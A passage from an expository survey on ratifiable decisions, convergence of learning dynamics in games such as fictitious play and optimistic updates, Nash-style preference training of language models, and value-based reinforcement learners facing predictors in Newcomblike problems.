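The argument for the mixed decision assumes that the decision is worth the average of the acts it could lead to. When each city has probability one half, going to either is worth 5, so the mixed decision should be worth 5 too. But the man believes that Death predicts perfectly and will be in whichever city he ends up in, so he should expect the mixed decision to be worth 0.

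Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about Tom and Tim, two brothers from an animal shelter who may be cats or dogs. Betting that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is betting that he is a dog. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog when Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, because brothers belong to the same species. Averaging two fair bets gives the wrong answer when the fact that determines which bet you make also shows that it will lose.

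Mixed decisions work if the predictor foresees only the probabilities. In the earlier game show, where opening box A earns an extra $10, the equilibrium probability of opening A is 11/20. If the host foresees only this mixture and places the $100 at random, with a 9/20 chance of box A, each box is worth $55 on average. The mixed decision is therefore also worth $55, and the contestant has no reason to change it. If the host instead foresees which box the contestant will open, the $100 is always in the other one. The contestant then wins $10 if the mixture selects A and nothing otherwise, so the same decision is worth $5.50 on average.

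The correction also matters for Paul. If he decides to press with probability 1/18, and pressing is still as strong a sign of psychopathy, the decision is worth −85/18, or about −4.7. At that point, pressing for certain and refraining for certain each have a causal expected utility of 0. Plommer argues that if a random device couldn't reveal anything about Paul's mental health, then pressing would no longer be evidence of psychopathy for a Paul who used one, and the example would have changed.

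Plommer considers unstable problems with two acts and two states where neither act is ratifiable. He proves that no mixture of the acts is ratifiable either, provided that each act is equally strong evidence however the agent comes to perform it. Since these problems then have no ratifiable decision, he concludes that rationality cannot require one. He tentatively accepts Joyce's account of what the agent should believe at equilibrium, but rejects Joyce's claim that mixed decisions are as good as the acts they mix. He holds that the agent should pick one of the acts outright, though he concedes that it will then want to change its mind.

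Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, raises the same difficulty about indecision. He takes indecision to be a real state of mind in which something like chance determines how the person acts. If Death can foresee the resulting act, staying undecided means certain death, while to the undecided man a straight choice of either city seems to offer an even chance of survival. So indecision is unstable, and deciding on a city is unstable as before. In a sharper version, Death is always right about acts resulting from indecision but only 60 per cent of the time about straight choices. A straight choice offers a 40 per cent chance of survival and indecision offers none, so the man has good reason to choose a city even though neither choice is ratifiable.

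Gallow replied in the comments on Schwarz's post that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium however we list the man's options. Suppose we add "remain undecided" and assume that it always leads to death. The equilibrium then gives this third option a probability of zero and each city a probability of one half. But being evenly divided between the cities is remaining undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Gallow concludes that a follower of deliberational theory should not treat indecision as an option.

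Schwarz agreed that the state where deliberation rests isn't one of the agent's options but held that it can still be the solution to a decision problem. Any theory that gives it as the solution must then take the state's disadvantages into account.

Their exchange depends on an assumption in the proof that an equilibrium exists. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a state that the rule leaves unchanged. To show that no act is better than that state, the proof assumes that the state is worth the average of its acts, since the acts in a mixture can't all be better than their own average. This assumption fails if Death foresees how indecision ends, because the undecided state is then worth 0 and each city is worth 5. The Nash rule still leaves the man at one half because it favors the two cities equally, even though either city would be better than staying undecided. Gallow's equilibrium is therefore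 a real equilibrium of belief, but Schwarz is right that it may be a bad state to act from.

Treating indecision purely as belief still leaves a problem. Schwarz imagines that Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. It seems he should just pick a city, without deliberating until he thinks he is equally likely to go to either. Joyce's argument can allow this, because it requires the man to use information only when it is free, and here getting the information by deliberating would kill him. But he then has to choose outside equilibrium, where the argument offers no guidance.

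A ratifiable option is not always attractive, either. In another of Schwarz's cases, the man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and a god will torture him if he goes to Homs. A second god, Dionysos, has probably predicted his choice. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will do something mildly unpleasant to the man in the predicted city. If he predicted Homs, he will release poison gas in the other two cities.

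| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. If the man settles on it, he expects the gas to be elsewhere, and torture is the lesser evil. Most people would still think he was mad to go there. Schwarz considers accepting that he should go, dropping the demand for equilibrium in such cases, or having him first choose between Homs and the other two cities taken together.

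Gallow would drop the demand. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, he distinguishes news that the world is good from news that one's act is making it better, and in his comment he says that only the second should guide a choice. A man who settles on Homs learns that he is doing 5 units better than he would elsewhere. One who settles on Aleppo learns that he is doing 9 units better than he would in Homs, so he should choose Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, Homs's advantage would rise to 10, and Gallow would have him choose Homs. Gallow's approach gives definite advice where equilibrium gives none or gives advice that is hard to believe, but it does so by letting the man make a choice he will want to reverse.

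### Whether deliberation reconciles causal and evidential theory

Eells hoped that self-knowledge would lead evidential agents to make the same choices as causal agents. The usual test is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the closed box. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed, while evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box because doing so is a sign that the million is there.

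Skyrms modelled an evidential agent whose act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as the agent grows surer of what it will do. An agent that starts undecided moves towards taking one box, because the evidence is still strong. As it approaches certainty, the evidence weakens and taking both boxes begins to look better, so it moves back. It comes to rest nearly sure of taking one box. Only an agent that starts close to certain that it will take both boxes ends up certain of doing so.

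Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that this agent stops deliberating too early. Its act is still evidence about the prediction, so it has more to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, the act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as deliberation continues, whichever way the agent is leaning. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but it eventually becomes certain of taking both, as causal theory recommends. This result requires that the agent can learn, by deliberating, whatever the predictor knows about how it chooses. If it can't, the two theories may still disagree.

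The method works in Newcomb's problem because, once the act is no longer evidence of whether the million is there, taking both boxes is better whatever the probability that it is. Death in Damascus has no option that is better at every probability. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to a version in which fleeing to Aleppo lowers the man's payoff by 1. Once his act is no longer evidence of where Death is, he should stay if the probability that Death is in Aleppo is above 0.45 and flee if it is below, so what he should do depends on where that probability comes to rest.

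The simplest assumption is that the probability of finding Death in Aleppo if he flees and the probability if he stays move towards each other at the same speed until they meet. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01, they meet at 0.5, and the man becomes certain that he will stay, which is what evidential theory recommended before he began to deliberate. A causal deliberator comes to rest undecided, with a probability of fleeing a little under one half. For the evidential deliberator to end there, he would have to start with exactly that probability and with the two conditional probabilities adding up to 0.9, or his leaning and his evidence would have to change at speeds that happened to bring him there.

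## When repeated adjustment converges in games

In Death in Damascus, only the man deliberates, while Death's appointment book follows a fixed rule. If Death instead picked a city each day and adjusted to the man's habits, as the man adjusted to Death's, they would be playing a game, where each player's payoff depends on what every player does. Since the 1950s, game theorists have been proving theorems about when such mutual adjustment converges. A revision loop with a writer and a critic has a similar structure but only partly meets the theorems' assumptions.

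In a finite game, each player has a list of options and receives a payoff for every combination of choices. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's options. A best reply is the option with the highest expected payoff given what the others do or are expected to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Nash's proof in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium relies on mixed strategies.

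In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2.

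### Best replies and their averages

Suppose each player makes a best reply to the other's last move, and both start with heads.

| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher | Who wants to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | mismatcher |
| 2 | heads | tails | matcher |
| 3 | tails | tails | mismatcher |
| 4 | tails | heads | matcher |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Taking turns wouldn't help, because only one player wants to change at a time anyway. Over the four rounds each player shows heads exactly half the time, so the time average of play is the equilibrium. But the last iterate, the players' current pair of choices, never reaches it. This difference matters in the next round because an opponent who spotted the pattern could win every time.

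Even the average matches the equilibrium only because this game is symmetrical. If the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, the same player still wants to change in each round, so the cycle and its average stay the same. But in the new equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/3.

Fictitious play, a procedure George Brown proposed, corrects this fault by giving the players a longer memory. In each round, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each option, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and makes a best reply to it. In ordinary matching pennies, if both players start with heads and keep their current side when the two sides are equally good replies, play goes through the same four pairs as before, but in runs of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 rounds and so on. The runs get longer, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so after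 100 runs, or 9,901 rounds, the latest run makes up only 2 per cent of the total. By then, the player with the less even split has shown one side 51 per cent of the time.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that under this procedure the frequencies of the players' choices approach the set of equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whether the players move together or in turn. In the modified game, the frequencies therefore approach 1/3, but the choices still switch back and forth, in ever longer runs.

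In fictitious play, the frequencies of a player's past choices may not settle on a single value. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, describes a game in which any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy for the first player. If the players start without prior beliefs, the first player's frequencies approach this range but never converge to a point in it, however the players break ties.

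Convergence can also be very slow. A common measure of the remaining error is the gap, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies to each other's frequencies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the gap is at most of the order of 1/√t, which is how it behaves in matching pennies. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture with a ten-option game in which the gap shrinks no faster than 1/∛t. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game in which the gap shrinks like one over the k-th root of t. Their game for k = 8 has 76 options per player, and cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

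### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge. The standard example comes from Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version, in which two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores if the numbers match, and the second scores by picking the number after the first player's, with 1 following 3.

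| | Second picks 1 | Second picks 2 | Second picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First picks 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First picks 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players pick each number with probability 1/3. If they start at 1 and 1, the second player eventually moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and so on through six pairs until they return to 1 and 1.

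In matching pennies each run was two rounds longer than the last, but here the lengths grow exponentially. Shapley found that each run is eventually about θ times as long as the one before, where θ is about 1.466 and solves θ³ − θ² = 1. By the time it ends, each run therefore makes up about 1 − 1/θ of the history, or 32 per cent, which is enough to shift the frequencies substantially. The share of rounds in which the first player has picked a given number keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent forever.

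The cycle can also arise outside fictitious play. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes it as surprisingly robust and discusses James Jordan's three-player game, in which play also ends in a six-step cycle. Players can be better off cycling than at equilibrium. In Shapley's game, one player or the other scores in every round of the cycle, for a joint payoff of 1, while their expected joint payoff at the equilibrium is 2/3.

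### No-regret learning

A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight, minus the player's own total payoff. A learning rule is "no-regret" if the regret divided by T goes to zero whatever the other players do. Fictitious play fails this test because an opponent who knows the rule can exploit its abrupt switches. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty for putting too much weight on one option, which makes the player change its probabilities gradually. In multiplicative weights, the best-known example, a player multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that grows with the option's latest payoff, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

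Suppose each player in a zero-sum game has an average regret of at most ε. The first player's average payoff is then within ε of the most it could have earned against the second player's average strategy, and the second player's average loss is within ε of the least it could have suffered against the first player's average strategy. Because the first player's payoff is the second's loss, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium as ε goes to zero.

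Nothing in this argument concerns the strategies the players are using at the moment. In matching pennies, let u be the matcher's probability of heads minus 1/2, and v the same for the mismatcher. The matcher gains by moving u in the direction of v, and the mismatcher by moving v away from u. With a step of size s, a simple rule for doing this is

u(t+1) = u(t) + s v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) − s u(t).

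Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + s². The players therefore spiral outwards, however small the step, until they reach the limits of 0 and 1. With s = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 rounds.

If the players adjust continuously instead of in steps, they circle without spiralling. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains this by analogy with a frictionless physical system, which conserves energy. In the game, the conserved quantity corresponds to the total distance from equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever regularisation each player uses.

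### Bringing the last iterate to rest

One way to stop the circling is for each player to respond to where the opponent seems to be heading. In an "optimistic" update, the player counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the ones before:

u(t+1) = u(t) + s(2v(t) − v(t−1)) and v(t+1) = v(t) − s(2u(t) − u(t−1)).

With s = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about half a per cent a round, whereas it grew by about half a per cent under the plain rule. The related extragradient method takes a trial step, checks the payoffs there, and uses them to choose the real step from the original position.

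Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that both methods bring the last iterate to a Nash equilibrium in harmonic games, a wide class that allows any number of players. A game is harmonic if the possible gains and losses from one player changing its choice cancel out, with suitable weights, at every combination of choices. Matching pennies qualifies, since at any pair of sides one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. So does every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which all options have positive probability. The theorem requires a small constant step and a mild condition on the game. The error then falls by at least a constant factor per round, which is called a linear rate. For plain regularised learning, they proved that the strategies move away from equilibrium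 at a geometric rate in a large subclass of these games.

Regularisation can also bring the last iterate to rest if the penalty is part of the payoff. The penalty continually pulls each player towards a reference strategy, which turns the orbit into an inward spiral if the steps are small enough. But it also moves the resting point away from the equilibrium. In the modified game where the matcher wins 3 for two heads, suppose each player balances the payoff difference between heads and tails against a pull equal to their distance from even odds. The matcher then comes to rest showing heads with probability of about 0.36 and the opponent with about 0.31, instead of 1/3 each. The players can reduce this error by weakening the pull over time, or by moving the reference to the latest resting point and starting again.

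Players with a common interest can reach an equilibrium by adjusting their choices one at a time. They are in a potential game, where a single score rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. With finitely many options, the score can't rise forever, so the improvements eventually stop at an equilibrium. If the players move at the same time, they may never settle. For example, two people who meet in a corridor both want to pass, but they can keep blocking each other by stepping aside in the same direction.

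### Two impossibility theorems

These methods all depend on the kind of game, and two theorems show why a universal method is hard to find.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who adjust their strategies continuously and deterministically. The dynamics are "uncoupled" if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell also assume that the adjustment rule is smooth and that small disturbances at the equilibrium die away exponentially. They prove that, for some games with a single equilibrium, no uncoupled dynamics of this kind can reach equilibrium from every starting point in every nearby game.

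One example is Jordan's game, in which each of three players has two options and wants to differ from the next player in a ring. At equilibrium, each player chooses between the options with equal probability. Suppose players 2 and 3 do this, but player 1 slightly favors one option. A small change in player 3's payoffs would make this position the equilibrium, and player 1 would then have to stay put. Because player 1's movement can't depend on player 3's payoffs, player 1 must also stay put in the original game, where the position is not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them tends to correct its own error. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, which means its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible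 if they add up to zero.

The theorem is consistent with the success of optimistic learning, because it concerns rules that must work for a whole neighbourhood of games. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in definite choices with probability one, if the game has one.

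A later theorem drops the restriction on what the players know. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of work published in 2023, considers any rule that moves the players continuously from one set of mixed strategies to the next, as long as the rule is deterministic and depends only on the current strategies. A state is "chain recurrent" if the process can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. The paper counts a rule as convergent only if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria, and proves that for a particular game with three options per player, no rule meets this strict standard.

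The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole in it. If every starting point flowed into the loop in the required way, the loop and the strategy space would have to match topologically. They don't, so some starting points must lead elsewhere. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their method works for amounts up to about 0.09. It covers a set of games with positive measure, so the failure doesn't depend on exact payoff values.

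Their informal summary, that in some games all dynamics fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, is stronger than the theorem. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial rule, picking one equilibrium and heading straight for it, reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. In the problem game, this rule fails only the stricter standard, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike. In practice, though, the players must compute the equilibrium before they start, and no efficient method for that is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any convergent rule whose individual steps are easy to compute would imply an efficient method for finding equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt exists.

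### Training language models on circular preferences

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a single score to each answer and trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. This assumes that preferences can be ranked, which fails when a group's preferences are circular. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent, and C to A 70 per cent. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. A model trained in each round to beat its previous version would move from A to C, then to B, and back to A.

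*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) treats the problem as a game between two copies of the model. Each copy submits an answer, and its payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answer to the other copy's. In the example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and every answer wins half its comparisons against that mixture. Cycling through best replies would instead use each answer in a third of the rounds.

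The last iterate is especially important here because, to use a time average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each request, or train another model to imitate the mixture. Averaging the versions' weights doesn't generally average their answers. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, therefore apply the extragradient method with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. They prove that the last iterate converges at a linear rate to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

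The 2026 theorem on harmonic games covers the three-answer example even without a penalty, because all three answers have positive probability at equilibrium. Real models fit its assumptions less well, because many possible answers are too bad for an equilibrium ever to use, and training a neural network on samples only approximates the exact update. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) also warns against treating the other copy as a fixed part of the environment, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. That is accurate only while the other copy doesn't change, and in self-play both copies are changing. Even a model that reaches equilibrium is only hard to beat in the raters' opinion, so it will make confident mistakes if the raters prefer them.

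### What carries over to a revision loop

The argument about potential games carries over most directly. If a writer and a critic share one fixed score, the text has a maximum length, and the loop accepts only revisions that raise the score, the loop must eventually stop. The argument fails without a fixed score. A critic that compares only the new draft with the old one may have circular preferences, as with the web page that is too plain and then too cluttered, and so count every step round the circle as an improvement. A model's judgement may also change with the wording of the request or the rest of its context, whereas the payoffs in a game stay the same.

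Guarantees about averages are much less useful for a revision loop, because a user wants one draft and there is usually no sensible average of two drafts. Optimistic updates and Skyrms's dynamics of deliberation both adjust probabilities a little at a time, but most revision loops pass on a finished text, which the next round may replace entirely. Developers can still adjust the model's probabilities by training it, as in self-play.

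The impossibility theorems don't show that revision loops must fail to settle, either. Both concern deterministic rules that depend only on the current state, whereas most loops are random and many keep a history. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give a reason to limit that history. Fictitious play fails in some coordination games, but players who gradually forget old moves and sometimes act at random coordinate in the long run with probability one. A long memory causes another problem in Shapley's game, where each run of the same moves lasts almost 50% longer than the one before. The players may go thousands of rounds without a change and still be in the middle of a cycle.

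## Learning systems whose choices are predicted

A single learner can face the same kind of feedback as two players in a game if its surroundings respond to its habits. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose the developer tests the car by having it pick a style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and the trial will probably show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to make up for the slower journeys. The developer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take much longer than in the trial and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial result doesn't carry over because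 it measured the value of careful driving when other drivers couldn't predict it.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose acts, including the probability of each one. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the act. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the policy. Learning then becomes a revision loop, because the policy affects the rewards that the learner uses to revise it. The surroundings may respond to the policy in any way, so the model can represent human drivers, who don't always reason well about rare events such as crashes.

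### Newcomb's problem for a learner

The process is named after Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking only the closed box and taking both boxes. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. They consider this realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly even when someone with access to their code knows the probabilities.

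Let the prize in the closed box be worth 10 and the one in the clear box 5, and let p be the probability that the learner takes only the closed box. The closed box is then full with probability p. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p, which is 5 more whatever p is. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which rises from 5 for a learner that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. In the driving example, giving way corresponds to taking both boxes. It is safer on each occasion, but a car with a reputation for it does worse overall.

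Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. Such a learner compares 10p with 5 + 10p. It never calculates 5 + 5p, because it has no estimate for a policy as a whole.

### Where a value-based learner can settle

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. This extends ratifiability from single choices to policies. The policy corresponds to the decision, and the act drawn from it corresponds to the performance. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

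Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. As the policy approaches its limit, the rewards approach those of the limiting policy, and so do the learner's estimates. If one act is worse than another under the limiting policy, the learner will eventually estimate it to be worse and stop choosing it, so the limiting policy can contain only the best acts. The proof requires that the learner's random experiments become rarer over time and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Common learning rules meet the second condition if the learner keeps trying every act and the rewards change continuously with the policy.

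A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, called weak ratifiability. All the acts it still takes must earn the same reward, but an act it no longer takes may earn more. Any policy that always selects the same act meets this condition, including always taking one box, so a learner that stopped trying both boxes early enough could keep earning 10.

A second theorem shows that every continuous problem has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Each policy produces some state of the surroundings, and a set of policies would be best if the surroundings stayed fixed in that state. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that return a set of points, implies that at least one policy is among the best for the state it produces, which makes it strongly ratifiable. Continuity is plausible when an observer has to estimate the learner's probabilities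 from samples of its behaviour, because a small change in the policy then changes the estimate only slightly.

Neither theorem implies that a ratifiable policy earns a high reward. In one of Bell and colleagues' problems, one act's reward is always 1 higher than the other's, but both rewards fall by 100 times the squared distance between the policy and even odds. In another, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who shows each sign as often as the learner does, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always shows rock always draws, but its policy isn't ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent who always shows rock. The average rewards below follow from these definitions.

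| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policy | Its average reward | Best possible average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always take both boxes | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | go to each city half the time | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty for leaving even odds | always take the act that pays 1 more | −24 | about 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | show each sign a third of the time | −3 | 0 |

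In the rock-paper-scissors problem, the only ratifiable policy is to play the three signs equally often, and this is also the worst policy available. A win and a loss together give the learner a net loss of 9, and playing the signs equally often makes wins and losses as common as possible.

### Learners that never settle

An epsilon-greedy learner usually chooses the act with the highest estimated value but experiments in a small share of rounds. In Death in Damascus, it always strongly favours one city, so it cannot follow the only ratifiable policy, an even mixture of the two cities. Its policy therefore cannot converge if it keeps experimenting.

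A softmax learner varies its probabilities more smoothly. It weights each act by the exponential of the act's estimate divided by a "temperature", so it increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate as the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested such a learner on a version of the Damascus problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and it earns about 6.7 on average. They did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each cooling speed. The learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but many runs ended at other policies when it fell too fast.

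Slow adjustment also ended the man's cycle in Skyrms's model of deliberation, so it might seem to be a general remedy. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that it isn't. The learner has three acts, and the expected reward of each act has two parts. One is the probability of the next act in a ring. The other applies only while all three probabilities are at least 1/4, and equals the act's own probability multiplied by

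4 × 13³ × (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4).

At equal probabilities, this factor is about 5.1 and all three acts earn the same. This is the only ratifiable policy. If the probabilities are instead 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the acts earn about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the act that the learner already favours looks best, and the learner moves further from the equal mixture. In the Damascus case, by contrast, leaning towards a city makes it look worse, which pushes the man back towards the middle. Once one of the three probabilities drops below 1/4, only the ring matters. The act before the most common one in the ring then earns the most, so the learner has a reason to keep moving round the ring.

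Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges in this problem. The theorem covers learners that try every act infinitely often, update all their estimates at the same rate, and become so sensitive that tiny differences between estimates produce much larger differences in the probabilities of choosing each act. A softmax learner meets the last condition as its temperature approaches zero. So a problem can have only one resting point, and learners of this type can still be unable to reach it.

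The rock-paper-scissors problem seems to have the same effect without such an artificial formula. Neither type of learner settled in any of the five runs that Bell and colleagues plotted for each. The epsilon-greedy learner kept to each sign for longer and longer before switching, much as the players do in Shapley's game. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slowly cooled softmax learners never converge in this problem. Failing to converge is hardly a disadvantage here, because a learner that shows one sign for long stretches mostly draws, whereas at the resting point it loses 3 a round.

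### How often a restless learner takes each act

Even if a policy never converges, the share of rounds in which it chooses each act can be steady. Bell and colleagues prove three results about these shares for learners that almost always choose the act with the highest estimated value, in problems where the same situation recurs every round.

If several acts keep a positive share, they must all earn the same when the learner has settled on them, because otherwise their long-run estimates would differ and the learner would drop the worse ones. Once the learner has settled on any one of these acts, another act must also look at least as good. If none did, the learner would have some chance of staying with the act forever each time it returned to it. Death in Damascus meets both conditions because settling on either city earns 0 and makes the other worth 10.

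The third result concerns acts that the learner never stops taking, but whose share of its choices shrinks to zero. If the learner spreads its experiments evenly over time, such a rare act must either look no better than one of the usual acts when the learner has settled on that usual act, or do worse than the usual acts once the learner settles on the rare act. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem fits the second description.

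Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner averages all its past rewards and has so far taken one box a hundred times, for an estimate of nearly 10. It then tries both boxes as an experiment and earns 15, because the predictor still expected it to take one. Taking both boxes now has the higher estimate, so the learner changes its policy, and the predictor empties the closed box. Two rewards of 5 lower the estimate for taking both boxes to 8.3, and the learner goes back to one box. Its next experiment earns 15 again, and it briefly switches to both boxes once more. From then on, each experiment leads to about one deliberate choice of both boxes. As the experiments become rarer, so do these choices, and the average reward approaches 10. The learner never stops switching, but it earns almost twice the 5 it would get from taking both boxes, the only policy it could settle on.

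That outcome depends on how the learner starts. If it begins by taking both boxes, it earns nothing when it tries taking one, so it keeps taking both and earns 5 a round. Flipping doesn't always benefit the learner either. In the version of the Damascus problem where Aleppo has the better payoff, the three results together imply that if the shares of an epsilon-greedy learner's choices settle, it goes to Aleppo almost every time and earns about 5, less than the 6.7 it could get from the ratifiable mixture.

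### Scoring policies and predicting oneself

One remedy is to have the learner evaluate policies instead of individual acts. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores each policy on a list, including mixtures, by the lowest average reward that its hypotheses allow. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 10 and 1. Taking one box slightly more often gives up the small prize more often but also makes a full box more likely, and the gain exceeds the loss once the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. The agent took one box above that threshold and both below it. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version.

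The agent didn't have to learn any of this, however, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Since the problem was fully specified, the agent's worst-case rule had no effect, and its success came from scoring whole policies. A learner without that information would have to follow each candidate policy long enough to see how its surroundings responded, which a car maker can't easily do when the response depends on its reputation.

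Another approach has the agent predict its own acts along with everything else. This can become circular when other agents are also predicting it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, handle the circularity with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that agents can consult about their own behaviour and that selects a consistent set of beliefs for all of them. They prove that such agents can approach an approximate Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the game at the start. A computer can approximate these agents as closely as one likes, but the computation doesn't show how close the approximation is.

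In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents also predict their own acts, but they converge to a different outcome, which the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with other agents' acts. Convergence is guaranteed only if the truth is among the hypotheses each agent starts with.

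The difference between the two results is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Wyeth and colleagues' agents treat the other players' strategies as independent of their own, so in a single round they would defect even against an exact copy. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory can treat their own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so can cooperate themselves. Against a copy that follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, and only defecting does. Bell and colleagues' value-based learners can therefore settle only on defecting, like Wyeth and colleagues' agents.

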